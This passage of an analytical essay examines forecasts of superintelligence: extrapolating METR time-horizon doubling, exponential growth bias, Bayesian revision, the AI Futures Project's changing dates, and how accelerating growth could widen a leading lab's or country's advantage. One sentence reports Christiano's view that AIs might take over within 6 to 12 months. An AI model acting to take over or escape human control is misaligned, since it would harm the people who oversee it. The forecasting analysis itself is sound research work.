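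The formula also treats every doubling as taking the same time. This fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, for tasks of more than 30 minutes, each doubling is about equally hard. But the longest tasks behind the 16-hour estimate took people around 30 hours, so six of the seven doublings lie outside that data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says trend extrapolation has a reasonable record in cases such as Moore's law, but assumes continuity and can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

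### Choosing the threshold

A model with a work-year horizon would finish about half of the year-long software tasks it tried. That alone would not make it superintelligent, because a superintelligence would have to greatly exceed people in nearly every domain.

Fox gives a reason why a year might still be a natural stopping point. If people can split any harder problem into pieces that take a year or less, a model with a year-long horizon might be able to solve anything in its domain that a human can. But someone has to split the problem, and the pieces have to fit together. With a 50% chance of success on each of ten pieces, the chance that all ten succeed on the first try is about one in a thousand. The model would need a way to notice its failures and try again, and even then it would only have matched people at software.

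A forecaster could instead choose the point at which AI speeds up research enough to bend the curve. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, gives a guess that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies double the speed of their research and development. METR later estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models at about twice the old pace by October, when the longest reported horizon of a public model was closer to a week. That suggests the threshold was too high, although METR doesn't credit AI with all of the acceleration. Going from a week (40 working hours) to six months (about 1,000) takes 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half at a 4-month doubling time.

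The table gives the number of months from March 2026 to several thresholds. In the last column, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | 3.6 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 | 28 | 49 | 21 |
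| Ten work-years | 10.3 | 37 | 41 | 72 | 26 |
| Forty-year career | 12.3 | 44 | 49 | 86 | 29 |

If the horizon doubles every 7 months, it takes 62 months to grow from a work-month to a whole career, but on the accelerating curve it takes only 17. The choice of threshold therefore affects the predicted date much less under strong acceleration than under steady growth.

Even the last row falls far short of the definition of superintelligence. A forecaster has to add a separate estimate of the time it takes to get from AI that can carry out very long projects to an intellect far beyond any human. That estimate has to come from a view about the research feedback loop, since METR's trend doesn't cover that period. If that period could last anywhere from six months to ten years, the difference between 25 and 28 months for the earlier period hardly affects the forecast.

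### When the curve bends upwards

On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings take 21 months, and infinitely many would take only 40, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9). The 10% is an assumption, and it matters more the further ahead one looks. With 5% instead, seven doublings take 24 months and infinitely many take 80, while with 15% they take 18 and 27.

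Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recount a famous forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. The curve fitted the past well, but the population's growth rate began to fall within the decade.

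When growth is accelerating, "doubling time" is ambiguous. It can describe the growth rate at the start or the time the first doubling actually takes, which is shorter because growth speeds up along the way. Li and colleagues take the model of AI research in which λ − β determines whether growth speeds up, and set λ − β at 0.39 for illustration. If a doubling time of 4.5 months describes the starting growth rate, their curve completes its first doubling in 3.9 months and reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 19 months.

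Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times rather than continuously. The date of the explosion then becomes a range, which does not narrow relative to the time remaining, even for someone who knows every parameter. A forecast of 20 months give or take 5 would, near the end, become 4 months give or take 1. They present these results as mathematics, not as a forecast of AI.

### Why people guess too low

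In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a figure for each of five years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict the figure five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. Psychologists call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

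Wagenaar and Timmers report in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* that participants' answers fitted exponential growth rather than a straight line, but with an exponent typically less than a fifth of the true one. Someone who shrinks the exponent to a fifth expects 148 to grow to about 400 in five years.

More data made the guesses worse. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students the same curves as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven gave answers about three times lower than students who saw three. Timmers and Wagenaar had suggested in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people judge growth from the first few differences between numbers, which are smaller when the points are closer together. If that explains the result, frequent releases of slightly better AI models could make fast progress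 look slow.

The way a growth rate is worded also affects how well people can project it. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) told 227 Swiss university students that a country had 974 cases of a disease, and asked how many it would have after 30 days. Half of the students read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other half that they doubled every three days. Both descriptions give the same growth rate and lead to about a million cases. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and 90% of the first group guessed too low, compared with 67% of the second. Growth in AI time horizons is therefore easier to grasp when described as doubling every four months than as the equivalent 19% a month, though most people will probably still underestimate how long the horizons will become.

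Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. More than 80% of the students in each group thought that most of the others would guess too low. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that earlier studies found the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

Working in steps helps more. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told Americans that coronavirus cases were doubling every three days and asked for the number 15 days later. People who first estimated four intermediate values gave final answers 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number. For AI, working in steps means writing out each four-month doubling of the time horizon: 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 hours. Someone who assumed the horizon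 grew by 16 hours every four months would expect it to reach a work-year in about 41 years.

A logarithmic chart also helps. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 people the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. For the slowest epidemic, which grew by 31% a day on average, people gave nearly correct answers from logarithmic charts but much too low ones from linear charts. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so people only have to extend the line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that their 521 participants extended lines accurately when the trend itself was linear.

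But a trend won't necessarily continue just because it is easy to extend. All these experiments define the right answer as the result of unchecked growth. Schonger and Sele point out that most such processes have some limit, so a logistic model may suit the long run better. Someone who underestimates exponential growth can therefore make a low guess that turns out to be right only because the growth slowed.

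Ostinelli and Luna (2024), in *Acceleration Neglect in Trend Extrapolations*, found another bias in how people revise forecasts. After an unexpected event, people neglect a trend's possible acceleration more than its possible slowdown. Someone who revises an AI forecast by intuition will therefore tend to underreact to news of acceleration.

### Revising a forecast

Suppose a forecaster is considering two curves that both start at a horizon of 16 hours. On the steady curve, the horizon doubles every 4 months. On the accelerating curve, the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. She gives the steady curve a probability of 70% and the accelerating curve 30%. All the percentages in this example are invented.

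Four months later, a company releases a model with a record 32-hour horizon. Both curves predicted 32 hours, so she should keep her date and her probabilities of 70% and 30%, even though newspapers call the model a breakthrough. Only progress she hadn't expected is a reason to change her estimates.

After a year, the steady curve predicts 128 hours and the accelerating one 167. Measurements are noisy, so suppose an estimate above 150 hours has a 35% chance if growth is steady and a 60% chance if it is accelerating. If the estimate does come out above 150, Bayes' rule gives

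P(accelerating) = (0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.35) = 42%

If it comes out below 150, the same rule gives 21%. The two results average to her original 30% when weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was. This holds for any consistent forecast, so someone who fully expects the next model to bring her date forward should bring it forward now.

The change in how likely she thinks each curve is moves her date by less than a month. Weighting the arrival times of 28 and 21 months by their probabilities gives 25.9 months before the news and 25.0 after it. The higher level itself also brings the date slightly closer, since fewer doublings remain. A much larger revision after one model would mean that she had ignored the noise or that her earlier forecast left something out.

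She could also overreact by counting the same evidence more than once. One strong model may raise METR's horizon, the ECI and its developer's own index. If she treated these as three independent surprises of the same strength, her probability of acceleration would jump from 30% to 68%. Agreement between trend lines adds confidence only to the extent that they measure different things.

Li and colleagues calculated how long it would take to tell the two kinds of growth apart under ideal conditions. Their observer sees every improvement in AI software immediately and knows both candidate curves exactly. If each improvement is worth 10%, their formula implies that the observer needs about 29 improvements to keep the chance of error at 5%. With their illustrative numbers, those 29 improvements take about 11 months, and the accelerating curve reaches infinity after about 17 months. Real forecasters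 see much less, so waiting for proof of acceleration could use up most of the warning time.

### Several curves and a late tail

No test can yet identify the right curve, so a forecaster does better to split her probability among several. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives another reason to do this, which is that progress might follow several of these curves in turn. The weights in the next table are again invented.

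| Curve | Weight | Work-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 25% | December 2027 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 35% | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 20% | April 2030 |
| Three doublings at 4 months each, then one a year | 10% | March 2031 |
| Levels off below a work-year | 10% | Never |

The median is July 2028, the same date that the most likely curve gives. But the table also gives a 40% chance that a work-year horizon comes later or never, which a single curve would not show.

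The slower rows depend mainly on whether AI companies can keep adding compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's own projection of its compute, they found that one-month horizons at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. Their model excludes an explosion driven by software alone, so it assumes the research feedback loop stays weak. Horizons began growing much faster in 2024 although compute didn't, which *METR Time Horizons* cites as evidence against such a tight link. Its author still expected horizon growth to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027.

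The same post explains why some people in AI companies thought the likely dates for human-level AI fell into two clusters. Companies might build it during the present rapid expansion of computing power. If they don't, the expansion becomes unaffordable sometime after 2030, and progress then depends on many years of smaller gains in efficiency. On this view, the years just after the expansion are less likely than the years before them or the long period that follows, so a forecast of "2032, give or take four years" would assign most of its probability to the wrong years.

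Even someone certain that growth will accelerate may have to allow for a very long wait. In the model Li and colleagues use, the time to infinity is inversely proportional to λ − β, so a value just above zero means a very long wait. Suppose, for illustration, that λ − β is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4 and that software is now doubling every 4.5 months. The median wait is then 32 months, but there is a 5% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 1% chance of waiting more than 135. The chance of exceeding a given wait falls only tenfold when that wait is ten times longer, which makes the average wait infinite. A forecaster should therefore quote a median, or the chance of arrival by a given year, rather than an average date.

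### Pauses

Nobody can predict from a growth curve whether companies or governments will decide to pause AI development. If all work on more capable AI stopped for a year, every date in the table above would be a year later, whichever curve was right. Six months at half speed would delay them by three months. A pause at one company might not delay progress at the frontier at all if a rival was close behind.

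Forecasters who count a pause in development as working time will misread the curve, because the flat stretch looks like a ceiling and the recovery looks like acceleration. They should count only the months in which work continued. If the horizon doubled twice in ten months and developers stopped for two of them, the doubling time is four months, not five. A halt to releases needs different treatment, because a company can keep improving unreleased models while only the public curve goes flat.

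A forecaster can give a date for superintelligence assuming nobody pauses AI development, and separately estimate how likely a pause is and how long it would last. Otherwise, two people who agree about the technology may appear to disagree about it because only one expects governments to step in.

People are even worse at judging the effect of a slowdown than at judging growth. The Swiss students also estimated how many cases a country would avoid by cutting the growth rate. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, among those who answered this question first, 66% to 76%, depending on the wording, gave a smaller number than their own two forecasts implied. In AI, a seemingly modest slowdown, from a doubling time of 4 months to one of 7, would leave the time horizon at 256 hours after 28 months instead of 2,048.

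## How forecasters have revised their dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its reasons when it changes its dates, so readers can trace each change to an assumption about the curve of AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo started the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. In 2021 he had written a year-by-year forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, anyone who overlooked the forecast's date could mistake it for a slightly muddled history of the next four years. The group regularly reports Kokotajlo's dates and those of Eli Lifland, who ranks first in RAND's forecasting programme.

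### Later dates in 2025

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In its scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, an intelligence explosion follows in mid-2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

The group considered 2027 one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but its medians (the dates by which it gave arrival a 50% chance) were later. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which accompanied the scenario, gave three forecasts with medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. Two of them gave a 10% chance of arrival after 2050, and a long tail of late dates like this makes the median later than the most likely year.

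Newspapers later compared the scenario's date of 2027 with a newer model's median and reported that the group had postponed its forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that this confuses two statistics. The table uses only medians, all for what the group calls TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

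| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

(The last row subtracts the year and a half by which the group said its medians had moved.)

Lifland revised his dates in July 2025, after the group corrected mistakes that an outside critic had found in its model and after METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. He revised them again in November because of early results from a new model, which the group published at the end of December.

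With Lifland's median settings and a horizon that grows faster than exponentially, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder. The new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five years:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate coding. The old model ignored the fact that ideas get harder to find, and a bug made AI's early contribution too large.
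- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need.
- About one year came from updated estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows.

The dates moved mainly because the group found faults in its own model. The group says slow progress in AI played a smaller part.

The new model's main milestone is an "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When Kokotajlo replaced the upward-bending time horizon with a plain exponential and kept his other settings unchanged, the automated coder arrived five years later, in 2034. But if the exponential doubled every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the date was 2030, so the doubling time mattered almost as much as the shape of the curve.

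He did not take the faster pace since 2024 as evidence of continuing acceleration. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, including ones where nobody expects faster-than-exponential growth. Developers also could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

Kokotajlo also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He kept his median unchanged, although he expected to move it somewhat earlier in one to three months, and a consistent forecaster would have moved it immediately. He widened his range and gave caution as a reason for leaning towards later dates.

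### Earlier dates in 2026

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario puts the superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months, and the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2028.

One of the lowest grades was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up people's work. AI Futures Project had published the scenario before METR's trial, and later decided it had overestimated how useful AI was at the start of 2025. It thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, because a low starting point counts against the forecast even if uplift then grew quickly. But AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders noted in a comment at Second Thoughts.

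Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's enlarged set of tasks and its results for new models had convinced both forecasters that the time horizon was doubling faster. They had previously assumed 5.5 months per doubling, but Kokotajlo now assumed 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

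Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. About a third of his eighteen-month revision therefore came from a change of opinion about what an automated coder needs, a question no measurement could have settled.

Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model, but their forecasts differ by two years. Lifland attributes most of the difference that the model's settings don't explain to intuition. AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that Kokotajlo feels progress in coding agents leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's own "vibes" are that it will take longer.

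In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a method that extrapolates coding uplift and revenue instead of METR's time horizons. The update's dates were only slightly earlier than April's, and it put progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

The uplift method measures how fast the speed-up from AI (the uplift), minus 1, doubles. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put the uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, so the uplift minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3 and doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues, and assumed that an uplift of 20 would mean an automated coder.

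Going from an uplift of 4 to 20 takes 2.7 of his doublings, or 13 months. The group accepts that staff probably overrate their own speed, but says a constant bias would barely change the doubling time. It would still push the date back. If the true uplift was 2 when staff reported 4, reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the group's November update, which Zvi quotes, all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance that progress would accelerate as it did at only about 4%.

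The group calculates that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. The scenario was still too fast on other measures, and Naam finds that its time horizons are far longer than those of OpenAI's agents on real work.

### Other people who changed their minds

Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI would take off slowly. Years later, in November 2026, Christiano said that very rapid progress was close and that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Zvi. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

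Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate is about two times. Greenblatt had already revised his views once that year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded his updated ones. He treated the first surprise as fairly weak evidence, since some models are bound to be big jumps, and gave more weight to the second.

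An earlier forecast by Greenblatt has been more accurate. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of extremely capable AI by early 2027, though he did expect AI to make research engineering about twice as fast by then. That is a much weaker claim than METR's, which is about the progress of the models themselves.

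Jack Clark of Anthropic changed his date before METR's report came out. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier guess. He cited creative-looking results in mathematics and a new benchmark called TasteVal, which tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results. On eight tasks from AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost. Scores had been doubling roughly every three months since December 2025. The test doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, a large part of what people mean by research taste.

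### Panels, surveys and prediction markets

Larger groups give much later dates. The table sets them beside Lifland's.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | Science continues undisrupted | 2116 |
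| Metaculus and Manifold combined | 2025 | AGI | None stated | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| The Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
| Lifland | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

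The two AI Impacts rows come from the same survey, which asked the question in two ways. A machine that outperforms people at every task could also do every job, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. This suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Their answers had also changed quickly, with the median date for outperforming humans at every task moving 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey.

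The AI Futures Project cites a combined forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Manifold, a prediction market, that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. That was close to Kokotajlo's median at the time, so his date was much less unusual among regular forecasters than among AI academics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI, 2050, is earlier than an unconditional median would be. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the 2050 date assumes that this happens. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, half of that 80%, so their unconditional median is later.

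Different milestones explain only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, since an AI could take over AI research and still perform poorly as a lawyer. To count as TED-AI, a system must match top experts at virtually everything, which is in most respects harder than beating nine out of ten professionals, yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The two groups therefore also disagree about the curve of AI progress. The panel answered months before METR's report, though, and its next answers would show how much of this disagreement is due to timing.

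### Which forecasts were too fast or too slow

Nobody can score a forecast for 2030 yet, but many forecasters also made predictions for 2025 and 2026.

In 2025, forecasters who assumed acceleration mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*'s faster-than-exponential curve projected that the 80% time horizon would reach four hours by the end of the year. In August, tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes and doubted that any model could reach four hours that year, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of about one hour, since 80% horizons have usually been about five times shorter.

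Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters generally overestimated 2025 benchmark scores. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later. Epoch doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of this. People can also expect human-level AI late for reasons unrelated to benchmark scores, such as doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter.

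Cotra registered predictions about AI in December 2024. When she scored them a year later for Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

In 2026, forecasters who expected growth to return to its old rate predicted too little progress. Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by December, but gave up that forecast in less than two months. Kokotajlo expected a slowdown that didn't come, and Greenblatt underestimated how much AI would speed up research.

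Assuming acceleration made forecasts less accurate in 2025 and more accurate in 2026. The most likely explanation is that *AI 2027* correctly predicted a research feedback loop but had it starting too early. Its model assumed AI was already speeding up research considerably in 2025, but the effect was probably small then. Two years of results are not enough to show that the forecasters who expected acceleration understood the trend better.

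Over longer periods, forecasts based on computing power have erred in both directions. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match humans by 2010, and in 1999 he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's later model gave 2040 for AGI, but compute and algorithms have improved faster than it assumed. With current figures, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

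Lifland's history suggests that he used to react too slowly to new evidence. His median for AGI went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five moving earlier would have been 3%. In 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo made his big revisions earlier. His median was around 2070 in 2018, and by the end of 2020 he gave a 50% chance that people would lose the ability to change course by 2030. Since then, his dates have stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030.

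In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of the scenario predicted that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. METR's report makes that look less likely, though people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

### How far one report should move a forecast

The AI Futures Project says METR's report influenced its November dates more than any other source. Forecasters therefore moved their medians by years based on a heavily redacted report whose findings they could only partly check.

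A forecaster's median date can move a long way on fairly modest evidence. Suppose she gives a superhuman AI researcher a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and spreads most of the rest over the following decade. Evidence that is four times as likely if the AI arrives by then as if it doesn't would raise the 20% to 50%, and her median might become several years earlier.

How much METR's report should change a forecast depends on the true acceleration within its range. An acceleration of 1.3 times would match the top of what Greenblatt expected and justify hardly any revision, while 3 times would justify a large one. METR doesn't rule out either, so a forecaster should average over the whole range instead of treating "about twice" as a measurement.

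Zvi complains instead that many of these people should have revised their dates months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their research, in Anthropic's case by at least 1.5 times. He made only minor changes to his own dates and considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. He has a point that people should have been less surprised. But AI companies gain from appearing to progress quickly, especially before a stock market listing, so it was reasonable to wait for outsiders to look at the data.

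The agreement among forecasters in November is weaker evidence than it seems, because the AI Futures Project and many others were reacting to the same report. That report relies on Anthropic's data, as does the uplift method that the project introduced in August, and Clark works for Anthropic. If Anthropic's index has overstated its recent progress, many of these dates are too early for the same reason. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis, according to the post by McCandlish in ETV Bharat, but this will draw on the same data. Public measures such as benchmarks and revenue would be a better check. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said he would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept growing fast or if revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue grew twofold or less.

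## What the growth curve does to the leader's advantage

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, superintelligence may arrive sooner and Anthropic may get further ahead of its rivals. How much further depends on the shape of the growth curve.

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability a fixed time L after the leader. If f(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the ratio between the two is

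ratio = f(t) / f(t − L)

The table applies this to a four-month lead. As before, d is the doubling time, T is the date of infinity, and p is the fraction of the ceiling the leader has reached.

| Growth | Formula for the ratio | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (1 + t) | (1 + t)/(1 + t − L) | 5 after 4 months, 1.4 after 12, 1.1 after 40 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 2^(L/d) | Always 2 |
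| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 2^(L/d) | Always 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 + L/(T − t) | 1.33 with 12 months left, 2 with 4 months left, 5 with one month left |
| Logistic, early doubling time 4 months | 2 − p | 1.9 at a tenth of the ceiling, 1.5 at half, 1.1 at nine-tenths |

If growth is linear, the leader stays ahead by the same amount, which matters less as both totals grow. If growth is exponential, the ratio between leader and follower depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead, so steady exponential growth alone doesn't increase that ratio. Hyperbolic growth increases it because a four-month lead contains more and more doublings. If growth is logistic, the leader slows down first, and the follower closes most of the gap near the ceiling.

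The absolute gap between leader and follower widens when both grow exponentially at the same rate. If the leader has a 32-hour time horizon, the follower has a 16-hour one, and both double every four months, then after a year they reach 256 and 128 hours. The leader's horizon is still twice the follower's, but the difference has grown from 16 hours to 128.

A one-time speedup can raise the ratio even if growth doesn't head for infinity. If the doubling time fell from four months to half a month and stayed there, growth would be exponential again, but a four-month lead would span eight doublings instead of one, a ratio of 256.

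The table also assumes that both developers follow the same curve. If only the leader speeds up, so that its horizon doubles every two months while the follower's still doubles every four, the ratio of their horizons grows eightfold a year even though both are growing exponentially.

### One country against the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes this argument about whole economies. American output is about eight times British output, and it will stay eight times as large if both grow at the same exponential rate. But Davidson expects growth to become faster than exponential once AI can do all mental and physical work, since a country could then turn output into more labour. (He says most economists don't expect AI to speed growth up much.) His equation is

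Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth, so the bigger economy grows faster. An initial ratio of 8 becomes 15 when the bigger economy is halfway to its date of infinity, and 71 when it is nine-tenths of the way there. Both countries are on the same hyperbola, with the smaller one further back, so in this model being bigger amounts to being earlier.

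The equation treats each country's economy as isolated. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, and Davidson accepts that the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three-quarters if they traded among themselves. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. He thinks the United States might pass half alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. Multiplying a one-quarter share by eight would give more than 100%, so he is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. Britain is a loose precedent, since its share must have started below an eighth.

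A country with most of the world's output might lose its majority if trade broke down, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the majority intact. But if a country with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would be level. He thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and points out that a fast-growing economy would soon make up its losses. Recovering from a fall to a third takes 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months if output doubles every year.

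Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. If the United States led in AI, its companies would compete to run German factories. To prevent copying, the government would have to stop profitable sales like these, keep out spies and hackers, and keep rivals from buying a robot or chip and taking it apart. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version of this is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

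In the hyperbolic row, the ratio 1 + L/(T − t) rises without limit only if L, the follower's lag, stays fixed as the remaining time runs out. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, L shrinks too. For example, the ratio is 1.33 both when a follower is four months behind with 12 months left and when it is ten days behind with one month left. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore makes a leader pull away only if copying fails to keep pace. Davidson says he is least sure about this part of his argument.

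If 51 of 100 equal partners can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Technology presumably has limits, and as the leader approaches them the followers should catch up, as in the logistic row. Davidson suggests that a country could stay ahead by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90% of world output took 90% of the solar system's resources, followers could match its technology but never its output, because they would have fewer resources.

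Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need more physical capital than everyone else combined, or about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thinks it unlikely that capital would double that fast immediately after AI reaches human level. He estimates that each doubling would take about a year, so the company would need nearly nine years, and in that time rivals could catch up and governments could step in. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did then, because AI might already have improved its own software a great deal by that point.

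### How long the leads have been

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long models stay at the top of the ECI. The table's last column converts each lag into a ratio of time horizons, assuming horizons double every four months.

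| Comparison | Source | Lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time before a better model replaces the one at the top of the ECI | The Decoder | 7 weeks | 1.3 |
| Open models behind closed ones on the ECI, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months | 2 |
| Two Chinese open models behind closed ones at hacking | AISI | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.4 |
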